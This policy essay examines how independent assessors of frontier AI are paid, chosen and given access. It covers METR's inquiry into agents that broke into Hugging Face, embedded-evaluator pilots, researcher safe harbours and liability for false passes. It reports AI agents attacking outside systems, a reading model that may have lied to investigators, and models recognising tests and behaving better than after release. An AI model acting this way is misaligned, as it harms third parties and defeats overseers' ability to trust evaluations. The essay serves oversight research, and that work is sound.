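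Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, and its auditors were largely interchangeable. AI has a few frontier developers and a small number of specialised assessors, so assigning assessors purely at random might send virologists to test a model's hacking skills. The experiment also did not test what happens when the audited company controls most of the evidence. A pollution auditor can measure smoke without much help from the plant's engineers, but an AI assessor may need the developer's model, records and computers.

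### Credit ratings before 2008

Investors cannot study every bond themselves, so they rely on credit rating agencies to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies selling bonds paid for the ratings and could in effect shop for the ones they wanted. An agency with a reputation for strictness risked losing business to a more generous rival. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage bonds that later lost much of their value. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistake of letting companies shop for the ratings they pay for.

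This history is weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat, since nobody assigned agencies to bonds at random. The agencies also misjudged the housing market, as did many investors who risked their own money, so the way the agencies were paid cannot explain every bad rating.

The Gujarat experiment did not examine the effects of competition, which in the ratings industry may lead established firms to relax their standards to keep up with lenient newcomers. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a policy non-profit that helped draft the federal FRONTIER Act's provisions on IVOs. He told CNBC that without government oversight, assessors that depend on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". More AI assessors would reduce the shortage, but could also give developers more opportunities to shop around for a lenient one.

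### METR's donations and OpenAI's credits

METR has gone further than most assessors to avoid depending on developers for money. METR says it relies on donations and that its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, CNBC reported. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

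That month METR also published its findings on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had let two METR employees and a contractor examine its internal records. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free credits for its models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

The investigators needed the credits because they had far too much to read, with records covering about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI at first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, an OpenAI model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

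Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher on the team, called the result a "slop-vestigation" and said the AI's analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. As The Next Web points out, OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, paid for the computing power used in it and made the tool used to read the evidence.

There is little sign that the free credits from OpenAI softened METR's report, since the findings were embarrassing and helped start a wave of demands for outside oversight. The credits were also worth less than 1% of what donors had promised METR, so it could probably have paid for them itself. A smaller assessor might have had to accept the credits or abandon the work.

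Donations would not have solved the team's other problems, though, such as its limited time in OpenAI's offices. METR's experience suggests that once an assessor has generous donors, a company can influence it mainly by controlling its access. Saurous described soft pressure on auditors even though his own employer takes no fees from the companies it assesses.

### What became of the embedded-evaluator pledges

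On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day to give evaluators "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports the idea on practical grounds, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also shares Brundage and colleagues' worry about harm inside a company before release.

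Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, though it says it would prefer pooled or government money in the long term. Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. The evaluators may do excellent work, but Accenture could lose that deal if they embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic has since given similar access to a team from METR, a group with nothing to sell, which at least provides a second opinion.

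OpenAI moved more slowly. On September 22 it published seven principles for its assessors, including that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Of the assessors with a published timetable, Apollo Research got the longest stay. It said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls. They must bring OpenAI into the discussion before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm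 something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. It gets access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant the request. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

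Critics said these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

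OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. These are fair points about a first attempt. Although Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, he welcomes the pilots because the company chose to run them. But the lack of industry standards did not prevent OpenAI from providing the level of access Altman had promised.

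The agreements give assessors more freedom to publish than the 2025 contract excerpts did. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control, subject to similar redactions, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce's full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

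Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this restriction could still hide the most important results. If Transluce's staff found something alarming in such a model and OpenAI kept the model in-house, the public would not learn of it, although the board committee would. Yet Apollo argues for embedding evaluators partly because of the danger from models that companies use internally.

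In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. Apollo's right to describe its working conditions did not get it the access it wanted, but readers learned in advance that a finding of no problems might mean little.

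### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also depend on people inside the company who will answer their questions. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for his warnings that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

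Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* reports that the researchers said in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The dispute may therefore be partly about what counted as sensitive and who had the authority to decide.

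OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It did not specify the further breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

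Nobody outside the company can tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without harming the people involved or revealing the information it wants to protect. The researchers may also be right that the company used a confidentiality rule as a pretext. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but they had not seen the evidence either.

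The dismissals could weaken outside assessment whichever account is true. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Engineers with such fears are unlikely to volunteer their concerns to an assessor.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. That did not happen, and METR was among the four assessors in November. But OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo makes informal conversations harder. A written rule on what employees may share, with a named person who can approve exceptions quickly, would protect company secrets and give employees less reason to stay silent.

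### Comparing the remedies

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluation. They want companies to use several evaluation groups, give each the same access their own safety employees have, and let the evaluators keep full editorial control. They also want evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Other proposals would change who pays or chooses the assessor.

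| Remedy | Influence it reduces | What a developer could still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Payment, and selection if the fund chooses | Restrict access | A new body to run and slower hiring |
| State assignment | Selection | Restrict access or lobby officials | Assessors who know the company less well |
| Several assessors with equal access | Rewarding lenient assessors with better access | Withhold the same evidence from all of them | More staff time and security risk |
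| Editorial control | Approval of publications | Limit what assessors learn | Possible release of secrets or dangerous details |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job with the client | Offer the assessor other business | Fewer experienced staff |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the most detailed proposal for pooled funding in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

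A voluntary fund would still depend on the companies, which could stop contributing if they disliked the assessors it chose. Koivula and Tlaie would also have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, help start the fund. A compulsory levy would be harder to avoid. But even a well-protected fund would only put other assessors in roughly METR's position, where they wouldn't depend on developers' fees but would still need developers' permission for access.

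The state could deal with selection more directly by assigning auditors itself. In November 2026, an expert panel that advised Governor Newsom suggested that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, an idea close to the Gujarat reform. But Gujarat assigned auditors by lottery, and an official with discretion could assign them less fairly.

Cheung (2021) found evidence of this danger in India's programme of rural road-building. Around a 2015 election in the state of Bihar, auditors rated roads satisfactory 64.9% of the time on average, but the rate was 7.4 percentage points higher in constituencies whose representatives were aligned with the state government. About a third of the gap arose because roads in those constituencies were assigned more lenient auditors. A governor might similarly choose lenient auditors for an AI developer that was a large local employer,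 or strict ones for a developer that had criticised him.

A lottery among assessors qualified for the particular test would reduce this risk. It would work poorly if only two or three groups qualified, because a developer could cultivate all of them in advance. A newly assigned team would also need time to learn the company's systems, whereas Apollo, for example, had already worked with OpenAI on how models behave when they know someone is testing them. Officials would have to assign the team months before a release, since a newcomer could do little in the few days that evaluators now often get.

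Giving several assessors the same access makes it harder for a developer to reward a friendly one. It also makes it less likely that a mistake goes unnoticed. If all four assessors in the earlier example had to publish, and their errors were independent, the chance that all of them wrongly passed the dangerous model would be 1 in 10,000. The real chance would be higher, because assessors share methods and a model that can detect one test may detect the others.

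OpenAI's four pilots don't offer this protection, because each assessor is answering a different question on different terms. Four full teams with identical access would take more of the engineers' time and give more people a chance to leak or steal a model. A developer could limit the burden by choosing two teams for its most dangerous models and letting others examine narrower questions.

Giving the assessor full editorial control would remove the developer's power to approve a report, but companies have good reasons to want some say. A report might reveal a trade secret, an unfixed security hole or instructions for making a pathogen. A fixed period for repairs before publication would deal with the security hole, but an open-ended period would let the developer block the report.

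The terms Apollo negotiated are a workable compromise, because Apollo can explain publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions. Readers may still have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Sending the full report to a regulator would help more than sending it to a committee of the developer's parent foundation, because the regulator has less reason to protect the company.

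The last group of remedies deals with people who move between developers and assessors. Koivula and Tlaie warn that former employees may own AI company shares that they cannot yet sell, and that assessors may hope for a job with the company they are examining. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among its protocols, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them for platform auditors.

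Long waiting periods before former developer staff can work as assessors are a problem in a small field. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and many of the people who understand how a frontier model is trained learned it at a developer. Some of that knowledge would be out of date after a year's wait.

Barring auditors from joining a client after an audit does less damage than barring a client's former employees from auditing it, because the assessor can use the auditors' expertise first. It may, however, put off recruits who hope to work for a developer later. Former employees bring fresh knowledge to an assessor, and selling their shares or staying away from their own past work would remove much of the conflict of interest. AB 1405 nevertheless restricts a client's recent former employees more than auditors who later join the client.

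## Researchers who test deployed systems without a contract

Independent researchers usually test systems through ordinary customer accounts, so they do not need a developer to hire them, approve their staff or clear their reports. This frees them from most of the pressures on hired assessors, but they must still accept the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close their accounts.

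### What outsiders can find

A hired assessor usually works to an agreed scope and a deadline. Independent researchers are more numerous, choose their own questions and can study a product for years. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found after release. Some researchers got past a model's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. Others removed a model's safeguards without detection by using the developer's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt a model to their needs.

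Outsiders also look for problems that a developer has little reason to pay anyone to find. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, helped show that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". A company that fears copyright lawsuits is unlikely to commission such a study, and an assessor hired to test a model for weapons knowledge would not have done it.

Independent researchers see less than hired assessors. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider may not know whether the model refused, a separate filter caught the request or the user interface cut off the answer. The developer can also change the model in the middle of a study, which makes the result hard to repeat. And outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

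### Rules that the developer writes

A developer's terms of service bind customers to a usage policy, which typically bans them from seeking harmful material or trying to get around the model's safeguards. Researchers have to do both to find out whether the safeguards work. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many of the tests behind published safety findings.

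A developer can enforce its terms by closing a researcher's account. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. He lost his subscription each time, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

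The authors withhold most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot check them. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. Their account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions with colleagues, and they admit that it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start such research. The account is good evidence that the fear exists, but it cannot show how many studies the fear prevented.

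An academic may need the same account for all her other work on AI, so a ban could disrupt much more than one study. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less prominent researchers also worry about losing the chance of a job at the company.

These risks affect which models researchers examine. Much of the work at the time was on Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could download it and test it on their own computers, without an account that the company could close. If researchers avoid the strictest companies, those companies' products get less scrutiny.

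Developers can also sue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorisation or exceeds the access it allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical barrier protecting copyrighted work. How either law applies to tricking a chatbot is uncertain, but OpenAI has already alleged that The New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking, when it asked a court to dismiss the newspaper's copyright suit.

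| Control | Who writes the rule | Who can use it against a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy and terms of service | The developer | The developer |
| Account suspension | The developer | The developer |
| Computer-misuse law | Congress, though the developer decides what access to allow | The developer in a civil case; prosecutors in a criminal one |
| Copyright law on technical barriers | Congress, though the developer builds the barrier | The developer in a civil case; prosecutors if the act was wilful and for profit |
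| Criminal law on certain outputs | The legislature | Police and prosecutors |

Only the last of these is largely outside the developer's control. In Britain, for example, it is a crime to create an AI-generated image of child sexual abuse, even with the developer's permission.

Developers need rules against misuse, because a criminal trying to get past a filter may type exactly what a researcher types. But the developer has to tell the two apart, and the researcher's findings might embarrass it.

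### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two voluntary promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which the company would not sue anyone who researched in good faith and followed its published rules for testing and reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, bring no claim for bypassing technical barriers, and waive any of its terms that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

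The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not have sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith. Otherwise it could make the promise and then withdraw it from anyone whose findings it disliked. A court would make the final decision, based on what the researcher did. This is fair in principle, but a graduate student may not be able to afford the lawsuit needed to show that she acted in good faith.

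The second promise, a technical safe harbour, covers account suspensions. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers. It would explain and review any restriction, and reinstate anyone it had penalised by mistake. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

One way to identify the researchers is for a university or non-profit to review them in advance and give them access through its own account keys. The developer can trace any misuse to that institution, which takes responsibility for it. The developer no longer chooses the researchers, although a cautious university might turn down risky but useful projects, and the developer could still refuse to work with institutions that criticise it.

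In the second, researchers use ordinary accounts and appeal to an independent reviewer if the developer suspends them. People without university backing, such as Southen, can use this option, but it helps only after a suspension has interrupted their work. A developer could offer both.

Neither promise protects anyone from criminal charges, since a company cannot waive the criminal law. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, to create safe harbours of their own. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encourages companies to protect people who look for security flaws but has not done the same for AI safety researchers.

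Raji and colleagues treat legal protection for outsiders as one part of a larger system of oversight. An independent researcher's finding, like a hired assessor's, still needs someone with the power to act on it.

### Reporting a flaw

The safe harbours would also require researchers to test only the systems covered by the policy, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. If they came across someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it at once and delete their copies. They would normally keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the company could fix it.

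Researchers disagree about whether to warn a company before publishing and how much detail to include. Longpre and colleagues say that some respond by sharing results only with close contacts. This keeps a dangerous method from people who would misuse it, but also from other researchers who could check it and companies with the same problem.

The 90-day convention comes from software security, where a company can often fix a bug with an update. It fits AI models less well. The same attack may work on several companies' models, so a report to one leaves the others exposed. Retraining may also make a harmful answer rarer without eliminating it. If the attack still works after 90 days, the researcher could publish how often it succeeds and withhold the exact wording, rather than publish it in full or say nothing. A shared reporting body could pass the details to every affected developer.

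Many findings don't need to be kept secret. If a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than it gives men, publishing that fact doesn't help attackers, and patients benefit from knowing it immediately. A confidentiality period makes sense only when the details would help someone do harm, and a developer that demands one for every finding is protecting its reputation.

### What companies offer

Several large developers had some form of safe harbour by March 2024, but most of these protections covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into another customer's account. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, who welcomed the change but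 found its scope ambiguous.

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. That month, IBM (2025) published a safe harbour for people who test for a "security flaw or vulnerability" without harming individuals, the public or IBM. The policy does not clearly treat a model's racist answers as a security flaw, so a researcher who exposed them might not qualify, although one who broke into an IBM system to expose a weakness could.

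HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that it builds on earlier protections for security researchers. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* rules for security research, a researcher and a company that disagree about good faith should look to common best practice. This is better for researchers than letting the company decide, but the rules don't name an independent person to settle the dispute.

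A standard policy text saves companies from writing their own and lets researchers learn one set of rules. But it protects researchers only at organisations that adopt it, and the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to do so. A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy, so a legal right would better protect a researcher planning a long study.

### The European right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to such a right. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to share data with researchers.

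Under the Act, researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and their like counts. To get internal data, such as what individual users saw or the results of the company's tests of its algorithms, they must first become "vetted researchers", as Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* explains. A regulator in an EU country, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides who qualifies.

According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025), applicants for internal data must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Researchers outside Europe can apply, but a journalist or artist who doesn't belong to a research institution cannot.

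The process has been slow. One team applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, and sent its request through the Dutch regulator. The Irish regulator, which handles TikTok because it is based in Ireland, replied about 80 working days later. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed five of seven conditions. For example, the team had not proved that its members qualified for vetted status or said enough about their independence and security. Two members had taken part in a pilot that discussed how the procedure should work, so applicants without that experience could easily struggle too.

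By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had yet led to access, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Researchers who want to study an election campaign may get the data long after the vote, though a careful check is reasonable when the data may show what individual people read and watched.

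The public-data route has produced firmer results. The Commission found that the social network X had imposed restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews and blocked researchers from collecting public data automatically. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision means that platforms cannot ban such collection by contract. The Commission fined X €120 million for these and other breaches of the Act. It thus overrode a company's terms of service in favour of the people studying it, which no voluntary safe harbour can do.

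Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that ChatGPT is now regulated as a search engine, because the Act has no category for large AI services. Researchers might therefore be able to use Article 40 to request OpenAI's internal data on the risks ChatGPT poses to its European users. It is less clear how far this access would extend beyond the search function.

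Even on a generous reading, Article 40 gives researchers data about a service but doesn't expressly permit them to attack its safeguards. The company also produces the data itself, so researchers have to look for other records to check it against. The Commission is evaluating the Act, including the range of services it covers, and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

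### British permission for otherwise criminal tests

A tester who checks whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a serious crime if it does. No company policy can remove that danger, but the United Kingdom has addressed it. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies were legally blocked from testing their own models for this, or faced significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

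The need for testing has grown quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The Act became law in April 2026. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to listed crimes. The list covers child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Hanson (2025) says in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that tests can also check whether an AI system helps with abuse in other ways, such as by giving advice on grooming a child.

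This power took effect on June 29, 2026, but it protects a tester only after the minister has drafted regulations, both Houses of Parliament have approved them, and the minister has authorised that tester. Until then, a researcher who runs such a test without some other legal defence risks prosecution.

The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it and charge fees. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government promised to set up a group of experts to help prevent leaks and to support testers who find the work distressing.

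These terms are strict, but the tests can produce abuse images that resemble real children. The scheme's weakness is that Parliament will not review individual authorisations, and the Act does not reserve any for people independent of the developers. A minister could authorise only the companies and a few of their partners. The public would then have to take the developers' word that their models were safe, although children would still benefit if the companies fixed the problems they found.

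### American protection from prosecution

The United States has no equivalent scheme for AI researchers, who rely on court rulings, exemptions and official policy. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could change it. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover a study of whether a model is biased or gives dangerous advice.

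Two court decisions narrowed the reach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create false profiles on job websites to test for discrimination, and a federal district court concluded that breaking a public website's terms of service in this way would not be a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to see information does not exceed authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

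Both rulings help a researcher who uses an ordinary account to ask a chatbot forbidden questions. They are less helpful to someone who keeps testing under a new name after the company has banned her, because the company can then argue that she had no authorisation at all.

Copyright law already exempts some security research from the ban on getting around technical barriers. Researchers asked for a similar exemption to study bias in generative AI but did not get it. In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights declined to recommend it, largely because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control over their platforms and not from the copyright ban. That reasoning supports the argument by Longpre and colleagues that researchers also need protection from account suspension.

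| | European Union, Article 40 | United Kingdom, testing defence | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a researcher gains | Data from very large services | A defence for tests that would otherwise be crimes | Lower risk of prosecution for some research |
| Who decides who qualifies | National regulators for internal data; the platform, under Commission supervision, for public data | A government minister | Nobody in advance; prosecutors and courts afterwards |
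| Can the developer still close the account? | Article 40 does not stop it from banning people who attack a model | Yes | Yes |
| Main weakness | Slow, and limited to certain services | Needs regulations and individual authorisation | Leaves companies free to sue |

### Would regulating researchers silence critics?

Opponents of licensing researchers fear that officials will deny permits to critics. Developers have already used their existing powers against people who scrutinize them. Midjourney suspended a man who was documenting its copying, and X obstructed researchers whose work might have embarrassed it. Licensing would give officials a similar power. Even if they never abused it, researchers who needed their approval might choose safer topics.

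Getting a permit also takes time and money. A newspaper that hears of a chatbot encouraging teenagers to harm themselves can now test it the same day. If it first had to register, prove its independence and wait 80 working days, many more teenagers might use the chatbot before anyone published a warning. The requirement would be hardest on people without a university or a legal department, who are also the least likely to depend on developers for grants or jobs.

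Lawmakers can unintentionally threaten the work of researchers who test deployed systems without a contract, as California's did with the loose wording of AB 1405, its law on registering auditors.

The case for regulation is that some tests can hurt people no matter who runs them or why. A researcher who gets a model to design a more dangerous virus has produced instructions that a thief could steal from her laptop. Getting a model to repeat its training data may expose a stranger's medical history. An AI agent being tested may reach computers whose owners never agreed to take part.

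Longpre and colleagues accept much of this argument. Their safe harbours would exclude research that breaks the law, invades privacy or harms users, and require researchers to keep dangerous details confidential. They differ from the stricter proposals mainly in letting most people start work and judging their conduct afterwards, whereas a licensing system would assess people before they start.

For most research, judging the work afterwards is better than requiring permission in advance. A study of whether a chatbot gives biased legal advice can do little damage, so waiting for approval would delay useful information for almost no benefit. Advance permission makes sense for the few tests where one mistake could do irreversible harm, such as producing a usable recipe for a pathogen, because punishing the researcher later would not undo the harm.

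A permit's effect also depends on what the law allowed before it. The British scheme offers permission for tests that were already crimes, so it can only increase lawful testing, which is a counterexample to the claim that every rule for researchers is a gag. Requiring a licence to ask a public chatbot ordinary questions would reduce lawful testing, because anyone can lawfully ask them now.

Politicians can also use the language of censorship against researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) recount in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that in January 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision against X and called it a "secret censorship decision". But part of that decision was about letting more people study what happens on X, and it gave those researchers no power to remove posts.

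### When only approved users get the full model

Vetted-access programmes complicate both arguments. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into well-defended networks or give expert help with dangerous viruses. It releases a version that refuses to do either and gives the full version only to approved users, such as a bank's security team or a vaccine laboratory.

The danger of misuse is a strong argument for restricting access to the full version of a system. If anyone who claimed to be a researcher could get it, criminals would make the same claim, and reviewing their conduct afterwards under a safe harbour would come too late to prevent harm. A developer that checks identities, limits what each user can do and keeps records of their requests is taking a sensible precaution.

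If the developer alone approves the users, it can choose which critics get access. Longpre and colleagues found that existing researcher access programmes often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, and that researchers believed it helped to know someone at the company. A programme for the most dangerous abilities could have the same faults, and the developer could more easily justify keeping its decisions secret. It could reject a sceptical virologist on security grounds, for example, and she would be unable to show that the real reason was her last paper.

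A long list of approved users does not solve this. A bank's security team wants to find holes in the bank's own network. It has little reason to publish a study of the model's weaknesses, and the programme's terms might forbid it. The public could read that hundreds of organisations had used the full model and still not know whether any had tested the developer's claims.

Researchers without approval can still test whether the refusals in the public version of a model can be bypassed. This matters a great deal because criminals will be trying to bypass the same refusals, so a developer has a weak case for banning the tests on safety grounds. A researcher who finds a way past the refusals should stop once she has shown that the method works, report it privately and withhold the details while the company fixes the fault.

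She cannot measure from outside how dangerous the full version is, so she cannot say whether the developer's restrictions are too loose or unnecessarily tight. Some people independent of the developer need access to the full version to judge that. A university or public body could review applicants' identity, skills and security under published criteria, as European regulators do for platform data. If it refused an applicant, it would give reasons and allow an appeal. The developer could object to an applicant by showing a specific security risk, but previous criticism of the company would not count as one.

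## Accountability for a wrong finding

Even an independent assessor with full access can be wrong and give a dangerous model a false pass.

Suppose an assessor tests whether a new model will help someone break into a hospital's network. The assessor reports that the safeguards hold, and the developer releases the model. Two months later a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die because doctors cannot read their records. The criminal is to blame, and perhaps the developer is too, but the families will also want to know why the assessor approved the model.

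### Who can demand an explanation

| Who asks | How they can get an answer | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that hired the assessor | Its contract | Withheld payment, a lawsuit over bad work, no further business |
| A regulator | A right to see the assessor's records, if a statute gives one | Suspension or removal from a register, sometimes a fine |
| A court | Orders to produce documents and testify under oath | Damages, or criminal penalties for fraud |
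| The public | Questions from journalists, researchers and donors | Loss of reputation, clients and donations |

The developer can most easily ask the assessor to answer for a mistake, but if the assessor wrongly passed its system, the developer may have got the result it wanted. It has more reason to complain once the families sue it, and it may then try to recover some of the cost from the assessor.

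California's agency will be able to suspend an IVO or remove an auditor from its registry. That would hurt a firm that depends on audits for its income, but it would have little effect on an evaluator that never had to register.

The public can judge an assessor only if it can see the assessor's work. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and colleagues surveyed people who work on or around AI audits. They asked 43 auditors for links to their methods, and only four provided any results. Several said confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing anything.

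Courts have the strongest powers, but an injured patient has no contract with the assessor, so she has to show that it owed her a duty of care. American law is divided on when that duty exists. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that a financial auditor generally owes it only to its client, not to investors who rely on its report. But in 1969 a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. Like her, the hospital's patients suffered physical harm, but they never chose the model or relied on its audit.

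### Negligence, dishonesty and honest error

The same false pass could have different causes. The assessor's staff may have got the model to break into the test network several times and left those results out to keep the client. They may have tested an early version and never checked whether the developer released the same one. Or they may have tested the right version with the best methods available, but the model recognised the test and behaved better than it did after release.

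An assessor that leaves out results is dishonest and should lose the right to do this work. One that tests the wrong version of a model is negligent, and a court or regulator could reasonably make it pay for some of the harm. An assessor misled by a model's behavior during testing did nothing wrong. If the law punishes it, capable people will avoid the hardest tests, where mistakes are most likely. The assessor should still have to publish a correction and warn anyone else who relied on the same test.

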